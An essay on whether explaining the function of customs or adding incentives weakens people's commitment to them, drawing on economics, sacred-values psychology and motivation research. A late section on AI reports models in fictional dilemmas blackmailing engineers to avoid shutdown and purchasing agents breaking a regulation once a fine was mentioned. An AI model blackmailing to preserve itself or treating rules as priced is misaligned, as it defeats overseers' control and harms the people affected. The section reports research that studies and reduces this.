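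An incentive can also convey information about a task or about the person offering the incentive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe how the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days, after which it would dock pay. Sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 within about a year. Many firefighters were apparently angry, perhaps because the limit implied that they had been cheating. But the commissioner had also canceled their holiday bonuses, which would have angered them anyway.

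Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) doubt that the information a reward conveys explains most cases. In one experiment reviewed by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but helped 40 percent less after the adult had rewarded them with a toy. The toy can hardly have taught them that picking things up is difficult or dangerous. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that a reward can make a person feel she is complying with someone else's wishes rather than acting on her own. The people who benefited less from a self-esteem exercise when they had no choice about it may have felt something similar.

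### Rewards that spoil a signal

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), analyze what a good act tells other people about the person who does it. In their model, a person may do the act because she cares about the cause, because she wants a reward, or because she wants others to think well of her. Observers see the act but not the motives. They begin by assuming that she is as altruistic as the average person, and revise this estimate when they see how much she does. If altruism and the desire for money are unrelated, the weight they give to what she does is

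weight = 1 / (1 + *sy*²),

where *y* is the reward for each unit of the act, and *s* is the variance of people's desire for money divided by the variance of their altruism. With no reward, the weight is 1, so observers judge her altruism entirely by what she does. As the reward grows, a generous act becomes more likely to reflect a desire for money, and they learn less from it. If people vary equally in both respects, so that *s* is 1, a reward of 1 halves the weight and a reward of 2 reduces it to one-fifth.

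A loss of reputation can outweigh the attraction of a reward. Suppose the average contribution is 1 unit from altruism, plus *y* units from a reward of size *y*, plus 4 times the weight from concern for reputation. People then give 5 units without a reward, 4 units when the reward is 1, and 3.8 when it is 2. Rewards between about 0.27 and 3.7 lead people to give less than they would with no reward. If people cared only a quarter as much about reputation, every increase in the reward would raise contributions.

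Bénabou and Tirole compare the model with an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson on 238 possible blood donors. Without payment, 52 percent of the women and 28 percent of the men agreed to join a donor program. With a payment of about $7, the women's rate fell to 30 percent, while the men's rose to 37 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase. When participants could give the money to a cancer charity, 53 percent of the women and 33 percent of the men agreed. The model can explain this by assuming that women care more about appearing compassionate, but the experiment did not measure that. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested concern for image more directly by varying how visible the act was. They found that money crowded out this concern, making payments more likely to backfire when others could see what people did.

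### How common crowding out is

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty economic experiments and classified them by the mechanism that might explain each result. In 49 percent, the results were consistent with the incentive changing how people saw the situation, in 29 percent with it conveying bad news, in 25 percent with it threatening their autonomy, and in 18 percent with it having a lasting effect on what they learned to value. The categories overlap, and few of the experiments were designed to tell the mechanisms apart, so the percentages mostly reflect the reviewers' judgment.

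In 31 percent of the experiments, incentives strengthened social motives. For example, Colombian villagers played a game in which each could take from a shared resource. Without a fine, they took 44 percent less than purely self-interested players would have. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less than purely self-interested players facing that fine would have. So a penalty can also remind people of a norm, or show them that others take it seriously.

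The reviewers caution that these games were about sharing and cooperation, where people have social motives that incentives can weaken. Incentives have often done better in experiments outside the laboratory. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, early studies often found crowding out, but later ones found many cases in which incentives increased helpful behavior at a reasonable cost.

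Titmuss's own example, blood donation, is one of them. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and also ran a field experiment. Rewards attracted more donors, and more valuable rewards attracted more still, without raising the share who were ineligible to give. But many of these donors had left neighboring drives that offered no rewards, so the total supply of blood rose by less than donations at the rewarded drives did. A 2013 meta-analysis by Claudia Niza and colleagues, based on only a few studies, found no clear effect of financial incentives on blood donation.

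A rise in the total may also hide losses among the most committed people. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study in which payment attracted new blood donors but reduced donations by people who had regularly given for free. If a congregation rewarded people for visiting mourners, it might gain newcomers but lose some of the neighbors who had always come.

### Teaching people that everyone is selfish

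Explaining a custom is more like teaching an economics course than imposing a fine. Students may learn a theory in which people cooperate only when it benefits them, but nobody pays them to behave differently.

In 1981 the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported experiments in which people divided their resources between themselves and a group fund that benefited everyone. Economics graduate students gave the fund 20 percent on average, while comparable groups gave 49 percent. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported a similar difference in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Economics majors defected about 60 percent of the time, and other students about 39 percent.

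Selfish people may be more likely to study economics, so neither comparison shows that studying it made anyone more selfish. Frank and his colleagues also asked students, at the beginning and end of a semester, what they would do in situations such as finding a lost envelope of money. A shift toward less honest answers was most common in an economics class taught by a specialist in game theory, and less common in an astronomy class. This is better evidence that teaching has an effect, but the students had chosen their classes, and because the situations were hypothetical, some may have become franker about what they would have done all along.

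Later studies better separated the effects of teaching from self-selection. At the University of Zurich, Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier examined students' real donations to two funds for other students, and attributed economics students' lower giving mainly to the kind of people who chose the subject. Daniele Girardi and colleagues measured students' generosity and their beliefs about other people's selfishness before and after a semester, and compared the changes in economics students with those in students taking another course. They found that studying economics had no discernible effect on either, whichever version of the economics course the students had taken. One of the researchers was Samuel Bowles, who had written the review of crowding out with Polanía-Reyes, so the result is hard to attribute to hostility to the idea.

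These studies make it unlikely that one more semester has a large effect. But Girardi's students were taking intermediate courses, and an introductory course might already have changed them. A student can also learn a theory for an exam without applying it to her friends. Someone who hears a functional explanation of her own custom may find it harder to learn the explanation without applying it, because it is about something she does herself.

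### Changing only the description

A fine changes both what people pay for an act and how they see it, while a functional explanation changes only how they see it. Most experiments on incentives measure these two effects together, so they cannot show how much an explanation would do alone. The last weeks of the Haifa study come closest to separating them. The fine had been removed, yet parents were late more than twice as often as before it was introduced. Something they had learned while it was in force was still affecting them. But if they had learned that the center was lenient, they had learned about the consequences of being late, which a functional explanation of punctuality need not tell people about.

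Some of the mechanisms also require someone to impose the incentive. A sociologist who explains mourning visits is not trying to control the neighbors or implying that they need to be paid. The explanation might still weaken the signal that a visit sends, because in Bénabou and Tirole's model observers discount an act according to the reward they think it brings. If a congregation learns that visiting improves people's reputations, a widow may discount a visit much as she would if the visitor had been paid, even though he gains no more from it than before. An explanation that visits relieve her loneliness would give her no such reason for suspicion.

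Explaining a custom's function may in one respect be riskier than paying people to follow it. A payment that weakens someone's sense of duty still gives him a reason to act. If he doesn't care about the custom's function, an explanation gives him no such reason, so even a small loss of motive could reduce how often he visits.

His neighbors may also respond differently when he stays away. *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives* (Fuster and Meier 2010) reports an experiment on contributions to a common fund, in which people punished free riders less harshly when contributors received private incentives. As a result, average contributions were no higher than without the incentives. If neighbors came to think that people visit mourners mainly to be visited themselves later, they might see an absent man as careless of his own interests and not reproach him.

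## Sacred values and the cost of practical justifications

Some of the Swiss residents who refused compensation for a nuclear waste site may have found the offer itself offensive. People often react this way when someone weighs money against a sacred value. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious. The paper's examples include racial equality and, among libertarians, individual freedom.

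Giving up a sacred value for money or convenience is a taboo trade-off. Paying a cleaner is a routine trade-off, since nobody regards either the money or the cleaning as sacred. A choice between two sacred values, such as which of two patients to save, is a tragic trade-off.

People can regard a custom as sacred too, or as standing for something sacred. *When alterations are violations* (Stein, 2020) found that even minor changes to the Passover ritual provoked outrage, especially when people thought the ritual symbolized their group's sacred values. Mourning visits, which religious Jews regard as a commandment, are probably sacred to some degree. A habit of greeting strangers on the street probably has no sacredness to lose.

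### Why considering the trade counts as a wrong

People find it hard to compare apples with oranges, but they do it at the supermarket without shame. According to Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, they find it morally offensive to be asked to put a price on their children or friendships. *What's bad is easy* (2007) describes surveys that asked how much money people would accept in return for environmental changes. Some respondents wrote long diatribes in the margins about the researchers' insensitivity.

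Tetlock and colleagues argue that being committed to other people partly means refusing to make certain comparisons: "To compare is to destroy." A father who works out what he would charge for his daughter has already done something a father should not do, even if he concludes that nobody could afford her.

Another, more practical reason may be that someone who considers a price today could accept one tomorrow. This is why the partner in the model of cooperating without looking leaves as soon as he sees the woman look. Elnakouri describes research suggesting that people who refuse to compromise on a value their group shares may seem more loyal and earn more trust.

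In one of their experiments, Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 participants a story about Robert, who managed care at a hospital. In half the versions, he could either save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend the million dollars it would cost on equipment and salaries. In the other half, only one liver was available, and he had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after long thought. Participants then learned his choice and rated his decision. The researchers combined several ratings into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7.

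Participants were most outraged when Robert thought for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital's other needs, with an average rating of 5.7. When he saved Johnny, the average was 1.5 if he had decided quickly, but 3.4 if he had hesitated. When he had to choose between the two boys, participants were less outraged if he hesitated, with an average of 3.2 after a slow decision and 4.4 after a quick one. It made little difference which boy he saved.

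The story did not separate how long Robert took to decide from how hard he found the decision. Participants may have thought that he came close to choosing the money, and judged his character more than his deliberation. But either reading suggests that a widow would think less of a neighbor who let her see that he had weighed whether to visit.

Participants who read about a long decision over the money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who read about a quick one (5.3 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, an attempt to reaffirm a value after encountering a threat to it. They acknowledge that the story may simply have made the need for medical resources seem more urgent.

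A functional explanation can break a different taboo from the one that an offer of money breaks. In another of their experiments, Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject speculation that treated Bible stories as ordinary chains of cause and effect, and they too engaged in moral cleansing after considering it. One such speculation was that if Joseph had not believed Mary and had left her, Jesus would have grown up with one parent and developed a different personality. A sociologist who traces a rite to ordinary social causes does something similar, and devout listeners may dismiss the explanation and keep the rite more firmly than before.

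### Better offers that made things worse

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied sacred values among people with a real stake in them. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Some in each group were absolutists, who rejected a particular concession no matter how much their people would gain from it. For example, 46 percent of the settlers thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel.

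Each participant considered a hypothetical peace deal. One version asked settlers to accept a Palestinian state and give up 99 percent of the West Bank. A randomly chosen third of the participants heard only the basic deal. Another third heard that it came with a material benefit, which in the settlers' version was a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The rest heard that the other side would make a symbolic concession. In the settlers' version, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

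The material benefit made non-absolutist settlers and students less angry about the deals and less supportive of violent opposition to them, but it made absolutists in all three groups angrier and more supportive of violence. Ginges and colleagues show the size of this reversal only in graphs, but they give figures for the symbolic concessions, which reduced opposition among absolutists. Among the students, the odds of expressing intense anger and disgust fell by nearly half. For example, if 20 percent would have reacted that way to the basic deal, about 11 percent would have after the concession.

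Another version offered the settlers a prosperous life free of war and terrorism instead of money, and this also backfired. Customs usually provide this less commercial kind of benefit, so pointing out their function may offend people even when money isn't mentioned.

The researchers could not randomly assign people to hold sacred values, so absolutists may have differed from the others in other ways, such as being more suspicious of generous offers. But suspicion does not easily explain why symbolic concessions helped, since these did not seem to make people more confident that the deals would work. Scott Atran, one of the researchers, later wrote in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) that offers had also backfired among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, even when the values had no religious content at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability.

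### When only the justification changes

Accepting the offers in these experiments meant giving something up. Other researchers have kept what people stand to gain or lose the same and changed only the reasons they hear for a value, or the motives of those who promote it.

*Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values* (Ruttan and Nordgren, 2021) reports seven studies with 2,785 participants. In six of them, people considered a sacred value less sacred after seeing someone use it for self-interested purposes. In two, they were also less willing to donate to a related cause, and in the seventh they were less resistant to trading the value away. Ruttan (2021) gives two examples in a blog post with the same title. People had less respect for Earth Day after seeing a "Happy Earth Day" message from NASCAR, the stock car racing organization, than after seeing a similar message from a conservation group.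 They were also less likely to donate to an environmental cause after reading a fictional report that many organizations had launched green campaigns for profit.

The result is surprising after Tetlock's, since participants there had defended a threatened value. Ruttan and Nordgren suggest that using a value for gain provokes less outrage than offering to sell it, so it does not prompt people to defend the value, and that it also changes their idea of how others normally treat it. If this is right, a polite explanation could do a custom more harm than a rude one. A congregation may angrily reaffirm sitting shiva if told that it wastes working hours, but may feel no need to object if a speaker says approvingly that it keeps employees productive.

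Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, compared moral and nonmoral reasons more directly. In three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, they used moral, nonmoral and control messages about technologies for crime surveillance and hiring. The moral and nonmoral messages both opposed the technologies and persuaded people. But people who read moral arguments came to see their opposition as more of a moral matter, while those who read nonmoral arguments came to see it as less of one. The pattern was consistent across the experiments.

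Two people can agree equally strongly that neighbors should visit mourners but differ in how much they see staying away as a moral wrong. A survey that asked only whether they approved of the custom would not detect this difference. The difference might appear if a visit clashed with a concert they both had tickets for. Moral conviction also has drawbacks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?* reports the researchers' warning that moral arguments can make people less willing to compromise and so contribute to political gridlock.

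Georgeac and Rattan (2022), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, studied the people a value is supposed to benefit. Georgeac and Rattan used an algorithm to classify what Fortune 500 companies say about diversity. According to Smith School of Business' *The problem with how we talk about diversity*, slightly more than 80 percent made the business case, that a diverse workforce improves performance, and 1 percent made the fairness case, that diversity is right.

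In experiments, the business case for diversity made members of underrepresented groups expect to feel less at home in a company, which made them less interested in joining it. London Business School's *The business case for diversity is backfiring* lists LGBTQ+ professionals, women looking for jobs in science and technology, and Black job seekers among the people this argument may alienate. The researchers told Time that in every study, a company did better if it stated its commitment to diversity without justifying it. The fairness case was sometimes as good and sometimes a little worse.

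A mourner is in a similar position to these job seekers. If she hears that condolence visits help the synagogue fill its daily quorum, she may wonder whether her neighbors came for her sake or to make up the quorum. Rattan advises companies to present their commitment as something that needs no explanation. Most people learn customs this way, and justifying a custom, even on moral grounds, may suggest that somebody doubted it.

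### How close this comes to explaining a custom

These studies changed only what people heard or read, so they are the closest experimental evidence on functional explanation. The experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues come nearest because they compared moral and nonmoral arguments for the same position. But they were about new technologies, for which nobody had inherited a custom. Participants also read the arguments as reasons for holding a view, while a sociologist may offer a function only to explain why a custom survived.

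The research on sacred values and diversity has a different weakness, which is that the speaker usually appears to want something. NASCAR's message was much like the conservation group's, so the sender made the difference. People may have thought NASCAR was being hypocritical, or lost respect for a day that anyone could use as an advertisement. In an interview for Ethical Systems' *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money*, Ruttan said that the effect might disappear if people saw an intense commitment behind the words. She mentioned the clothing company Patagonia, which tells customers not to buy its jackets and offers to repair their old ones. A sociologist who explains shiva gains little if people believe him, and a rabbi who gives the same explanation may have sat with hundreds of mourners, so their listeners have less reason to be cynical than NASCAR's audience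 did.

Most of the outcomes were also attitudes, measured soon after people read a short text. A neighbor who has visited mourners for thirty years might feel slightly differently about the custom after a lecture on its practical benefits, then return to his usual view by the next funeral. Or he might hear practical justifications so often that small effects add up. These experiments cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

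Practical reasons can also be useful. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports that moral arguments against people's existing views worked better than nonmoral ones if those views had a moral basis, and worse if they did not. Someone who has never felt obliged to visit mourners may therefore respond better to a practical reason, which could help him adopt the rule. Ruttan told Ethical Systems that she begins her business school teaching with the financial returns on social responsibility. Her research makes her uneasy about this, but she feels she needs the argument to have legitimacy with her students.

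### When people bend

People who call a value absolute do not always treat it that way. Tetlock and colleagues caution that these are stated preferences, which people's actual choices may contradict. Tetlock (2003) says in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a violation of a sacred value once somebody redescribes it as a routine or tragic trade-off. An administrator who says he saved a million dollars by letting a child die will be condemned, but he may get more sympathy if he says the money kept two other children alive.

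*The price of your soul* describes a harder test, which used real money. Its 43 participants could auction their answers to questions about their values, and on average they offered 58.6 percent of them for sale. Not all the questions were about sacred values, so this does not show that people sold what they held most dear. The refusals are more informative. Participants usually explained them in terms of right and wrong, and 96.4 percent of the values they refused to sell were unchanged when the researchers checked six to fourteen months later. So some values survive an offer of money, though people may exaggerate how many.

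If people can compromise on a value and still care about it, as this evidence suggests, a practical remark about a custom is unlikely to destroy that value at once. But the success of redescription also shows that people's willingness to give something up depends heavily on how it is described, and a functional explanation describes the custom in new terms.

### Functions stated in moral terms

The function of mourning visits can be explained in moral rather than practical terms. A rabbi could say that they exist so that nobody has to grieve alone, and most of his congregation would regard that as a moral purpose. Judging by the experiments on moral arguments, giving this explanation should not make the custom seem less moral, and might make it seem more so.

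Some explanations might even make a practice more sacred. Transparent Replications repeated an experiment by Chen, Ruttan and Feinberg on works of art and reproduced 90 percent of its findings. In both the original and the replication, the more people thought an artwork had a deeper meaning for a vast number of others, the more sacred they considered it. Explaining what shiva has meant to generations of mourners could have the same effect, though the experiment looked at artworks rather than customs.

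But a moral function may not protect the custom the way the old duty did. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* points out that a sacred value can supply a rule that saves people from weighing each case. For example, people who don't drink never have to ask whether they have had enough. A function stated in moral terms supplies no such rule, so, like any other function, it invites exceptions.

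A practical justification for visiting a widow also gives a man a more respectable excuse for staying away. If he stays home to watch a film, he has put his own comfort before a duty, and he probably knows it. If he visits a lonely uncle instead, he can tell himself that he chose between two people who needed him. He may be right, but the widow still has one fewer visitor, and if several neighbors reason the same way, she may spend the evening alone.

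## When giving reasons strengthens commitment to a rule

Explaining the reasons for a rule often strengthens people's commitment to it. Much of the evidence comes from research on self-determination theory, an account of human motivation associated with the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. They and their colleagues study internalization, the process by which a person comes to follow an externally given rule as her own.

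### From outside pressure to a rule of one's own

Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues (2018), in *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance*, describe how fully a person can internalize a rule. If a school bans phones in class, a student who obeys only to avoid punishment has not internalized the rule at all. A student who obeys because she would otherwise feel guilty has taken the rule in without fully accepting it, which psychologists call introjection. If she sees that the ban protects something she cares about, such as being able to concentrate, she identifies with it. In the fullest form, integration, she has also reconciled the rule with her other values. People often have several of these motives at once, and a student can come to identify with a rule without first obeying it under pressure.

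These differences seem to affect behavior, though most of the findings are correlations. People with introjected motives tend to try hard at first, but are more anxious and more likely to drop out later. People who identify with an activity tend to persist and perform better.

A rationale should help a student commit to a rule, because she can hardly see that the rule protects something she values if she does not know what it protects. Vansteenkiste and colleagues think she also has to feel free in following the rule, able to do what it requires, and connected to the person who introduced it. If she likes her teacher but the other conditions are missing, she may obey just to please him.

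The theory doesn't fit mourning visits well. In it, a person who identifies with a rule still follows it as a means to something she values, so a man who visits because he cares about relieving loneliness would count as having internalized the custom. A man who wholeheartedly believes he owes the family a visit might count too, but only the first man has a reason to stay home when the widow already has company. Scores on a questionnaire about internalization could therefore stay the same, or even rise, when a neighbor stops visiting out of duty and starts visiting to relieve loneliness.

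### Experiments on rationales

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, gave university students a boring task. They varied whether the experimenter explained why it was useful, acknowledged how the students might feel about it, and invited rather than ordered them to do it. Students who received more of these kinds of support valued the task more and worked on it more during a free period afterwards.

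Some students continued without much support, but their persistence had little to do with whether they enjoyed or valued the task. Deci and colleagues took this as evidence of introjection. Their method is useful for studying customs because it can distinguish groups that behave alike but have different motives.

The experiment combined a rationale with other kinds of support, so its results don't isolate the rationale's effect. A 2008 experiment by Hyungshim Jang varied only the rationale. Students who heard why a statistics lesson was worth their effort stayed engaged throughout and understood the concepts better than the other students, whose engagement declined.

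In 2017 Steingut, Patall and Trimble combined 23 experiments that compared giving a rationale with giving none. According to Vansteenkiste and colleagues, who include Patall, rationales had medium-sized positive effects on people's sense of autonomy and on how much they valued the task, and small positive effects on their engagement and performance. Rationales did not make people feel more connected to others, and they made people feel less competent, perhaps because hearing that a task matters makes failure seem worse. They had no effect on controlled motivation, which comes from pressure or guilt, or on autonomous motivation, which comes from interest or personal values. Only a few experiments measured some of these outcomes, including competence and controlled motivation.

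The lack of an effect on autonomous motivation is awkward for the theory because autonomous motivation is the outcome closest to internalization. This result suggests that a rationale can convince someone a task is worthwhile without making her want to do it for her own reasons.

Giving reasons helped most when the task was uninteresting. It also increased engagement more when the speaker acknowledged people's negative feelings. A rabbi who admits that visiting a house of mourning can be uncomfortable might therefore persuade reluctant visitors better than one who only lists the benefits.

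### Why some reasons work better than others

A vague reason can make people feel pressured without leading them to accept what is asked of them. In one experiment that Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe, students in a physical education class heard that a new exercise was "important for their future". They felt more of the guilt and anxiety typical of introjection, but did not identify with the exercise.

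More specific reasons also differ in their effects. In another set of experiments, children aged 11 and 12, some of them obese, read a text after hearing that it would help them either to be healthy or to look attractive. Those who heard about health were more involved, understood the text better, and still did better on a test four weeks later. Self-determination theorists explain this by distinguishing intrinsic goals, such as health, friendship and helping the community, from extrinsic ones, such as money, looks and status. A practical reason that appeals to a person's own benefit, such as health, can therefore still strengthen motivation.

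Giving two good reasons can also be less effective than giving one. Some participants heard that reading about recycling would help them contribute to their community, while others heard that it would also save them money. The second group was less involved and performed worse. Crowding out could explain this result, although nobody was paid. A speaker who adds a practical benefit to a moral reason may unintentionally weaken his case.

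Vansteenkiste led several of these experiments, though he and his colleagues say that researchers from other traditions have reported similar findings. They also suspect that giving people familiar reasons irritates them, because it seems to imply that they have not understood something obvious. No experiment had tested this directly when they wrote. If they are right, an explanation of shiva might help someone who has never thought about it but annoy a regular visitor.

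### Parents who explain

The psychologist Martin Hoffman used the term "induction" for discipline in which a parent points out how a child's behavior affects someone else. He contrasted it with punishing the child or withdrawing affection. A boy who hears that his sister is crying because he took her bear may feel sorry for her, which gives him a reason to leave the bear alone even when his parents are out of the room.

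Much of the research on parents' explanations is correlational. In studies that Vansteenkiste and colleagues review, adolescents accepted prohibitions more readily if they thought their parents had introduced them considerately and given a sensible reason. In a study that followed adolescents for a year, those with such parents came to identify more with the prohibitions and were less defiant. The pattern was similar for rules about friendships and rules about morality.

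The explanations may not have caused these results. Parents may explain more to children who already listen, and punish children who don't. Following families for a year helps show which came first, but affectionate parents may both explain more and have more cooperative children for other reasons. The studies are also only indirect evidence about induction, because they measured a general style of parenting in which the reasons need not have concerned the effect on other people.

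An experiment with teenage girls who had emotional and behavioral problems avoids the first difficulty. The researchers randomly assigned the girls to different versions of a workshop on solving problems with other people. In one version, the instructor explained the purpose of the work, offered choices and showed empathy. These girls found the workshop more valuable, were less frustrated and thought the instructor more competent. But the instructor was not their parent, and the explanation was again only part of what they received.

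### Explained removals on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion website made up of communities with their own rules, and moderators remove posts that break them. Moderators explain only some removals, so researchers can compare a very large number of cases with and without explanations.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million posts. It found that explanations often taught users about a community's norms, and that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. It concluded that communities could do better if moderators educated users instead of punishing them.

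This was not a randomized trial, and moderators may explain more often to users who seem willing to learn, or in communities whose rules are easier to follow. The explanations could also have worked by telling people what the rule was. If a community requires every title to be a question, a user who learns this can write an acceptable title next time without knowing why the rule exists or caring about it. People who break a custom often don't know the rule either. A visitor who greets a mourner at the door may only need to hear that visitors do not do this.

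In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users were more likely to think the removal fair, and to expect to post again, if they had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines. People who read guidelines may already be more cooperative, but the result agrees with research in other settings. *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that explanations strongly influenced whether people considered a decision fair and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew in response.

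*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) studies people who see a moderator explain the removal of someone else's post. Using 85.5 million posts from two large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science, it matches users who saw such an explanation in June 2022 with similar users who did not. Those who saw one went on to post more and interact more with others. This suggests that public explanations can encourage participation, but it does not show that the bystanders followed the rules better. Because the study compares seeing an explanation with seeing none, it also cannot separate the effect of the reason from the effect of seeing a moderator at work.

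### Whether these findings conflict with the earlier ones

Practical justifications made some values seem less sacred or less moral, whereas most of the reasons in this research helped, partly because they were about different things. The experimenters mostly told people how a task would benefit them or their community. The parents in Hoffman's work explained how an act affected another person, and Reddit's moderators explained what a rule required and how it fitted the community. None of them told people that a practice they had long followed for one reason had survived for another. A functional explanation of mourning visits does tell people this, although it may also mention the welfare of others.

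The participants also differed in how committed they already were. Many of the students had no reason to do the task until somebody gave them one, the adolescents were hearing about limits they might well have wanted to resist, and the Reddit users had just had a post removed. These groups had little commitment for an explanation to weaken, whereas the participants in research on sacred values already cared about the value in question.

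Both sets of findings could therefore be true. Suppose that a practical reason gives everyone who hears it 4 units of motivation, but halves whatever sense of duty they already had. A man with no sense of duty gains 4 units. A man whose sense of duty was worth 6 units loses 3 and gains 4, so he ends with 7. But a man who started with 12 units ends with only 10. In general, if the reason adds *r* units and removes a share *k* of an existing duty worth *d*, it increases motivation only when

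*r* > *kd*.

In this example, giving reasons strengthens the commitment of people whose sense of duty is worth less than 8 units and weakens it for those above that level. The same lecture would persuade newcomers to visit a house of mourning and weaken the commitment of its most dependable visitors. Very few families in Fishbane's congregation described themselves as observant, so the rabbi's explanations may have strengthened commitment more than they weakened it.

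The figures are invented, and a moral reason might not reduce the sense of duty at all, but researchers could test the pattern. They could give the same functional explanation to longstanding followers of a custom and to people just learning it, and give other groups a moral reason or no reason. They would need to measure whether people followed the custom months later, especially when it was inconvenient. If the explanation increased adherence equally among longstanding followers and learners, the worry that it replaces a duty with a purpose would be much weaker.

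### AI systems as followers of rules

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI systems. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants in an imaginary company and recommend a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When their instructions cited a state regulation requiring certified suppliers but mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time.

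The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely but possible and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 percent to 34 percent, though five models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the day-care centers in Haifa. They estimate the expected fine at only $480, so breaking the rule saved money. But a model that only calculated costs would also have broken the rule when no fine was mentioned. Mentioning the fine seems to have led some models to treat it as the price of breaking a rule they had treated as a requirement.

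Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording, the penalty and the pressure on the models, but did not tell them what the regulation was for. The closest they came was to mention that local groups were criticizing companies over uncertified suppliers. When they mentioned this criticism instead of the regulation, with no penalty, average compliance was 94 percent, compared with 69 percent when the models were told only that a regulation existed. Mentioning the criticism conveyed that people disapproved, which is different from explaining the purpose of a rule.

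AI developers have tested the effect of giving reasons more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addressed the problem that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training a model on examples of good responses reduced its rate of blackmail from 22 percent to 15 percent, and training it on examples that also included ethical deliberation reduced the rate to 3 percent.

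In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave models documents that attributed the same preferences among cheeses to different values, then trained all the models on identical examples of those preferences. Each model applied the values in its document to unrelated subjects, such as art and transportation. The examples alone did not determine what a model would do in a new situation, because they fit more than one reason. People learning a custom may face a similar uncertainty. A child who has only seen adults visit mourners cannot tell from this whether she should also visit a neighbor who has lost his job.

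These results do not settle what happens when people learn the function of a custom. Training alters a model directly and can repeat a reason across thousands of examples, while a person who hears a lecture still has her upbringing and her neighbors' expectations. The reasons in the blackmail experiment were also ethical ones, chosen to support the behavior the developers wanted, and did not reveal an unsuspected function of something the model already did out of duty. A language model that treats a fine as a price may be reproducing what it learned from human writing about fines, including descriptions of the Haifa study, so its behavior is not independent evidence that people respond the same way.

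## Whether modern societies lose traditions by having to justify them

Several sociologists have argued that a whole society can stop treating its traditions as things to follow without further justification. They call this change detraditionalization. People in a detraditionalized society may keep many old customs, but they expect to be able to say why.

### Disenchantment

The German sociologist Max Weber gave an early account of this change, which he called the disenchantment of the world, in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*. He meant that modern people believe they could find out how the things around them work if they wanted to, and that no mysterious powers are involved. They do not necessarily understand those things better. A passenger on a streetcar usually has no idea what makes it move, and Weber thought that people in much simpler societies knew far more about their own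 tools.

Some rites depend on the belief that spirits or other incalculable powers respond to them. People in a disenchanted society assume that everything has an ordinary explanation, so they cannot hold that belief with much confidence. They may therefore give up such a rite before anyone has explained it. A sociologist who then tells them its function may do little further damage, because they already assumed it had an ordinary explanation. This argument does not apply to customs that never relied on such powers, such as a visit that a neighbor makes simply because he thinks he owes it.

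### Traditions that officials plan

Habermas, whose theory of public debate Elster discussed, argued that governments can weaken a tradition just by managing it, even if they contradict nothing its followers believe. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), he observed that governments had taken over much of economic planning. He thought they therefore needed more legitimation, meaning that citizens had to accept many more of their decisions as rightful. Governments could try to obtain this acceptance by appealing to traditions, but in his view "there is no administrative production of meaning".

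1. A tradition keeps its force while people pass it on without planning to, or while they interpret or criticize it for what it has to tell them.
2. Officials who plan with a tradition treat it as one possible arrangement among several.
3. The people affected then notice that things could be otherwise, and ask for a justification.
4. Officials cannot supply one by decree, because only open discussion can settle the matter once people have begun to question it.
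5. So planning weakens traditions, including those the planners hoped to use.

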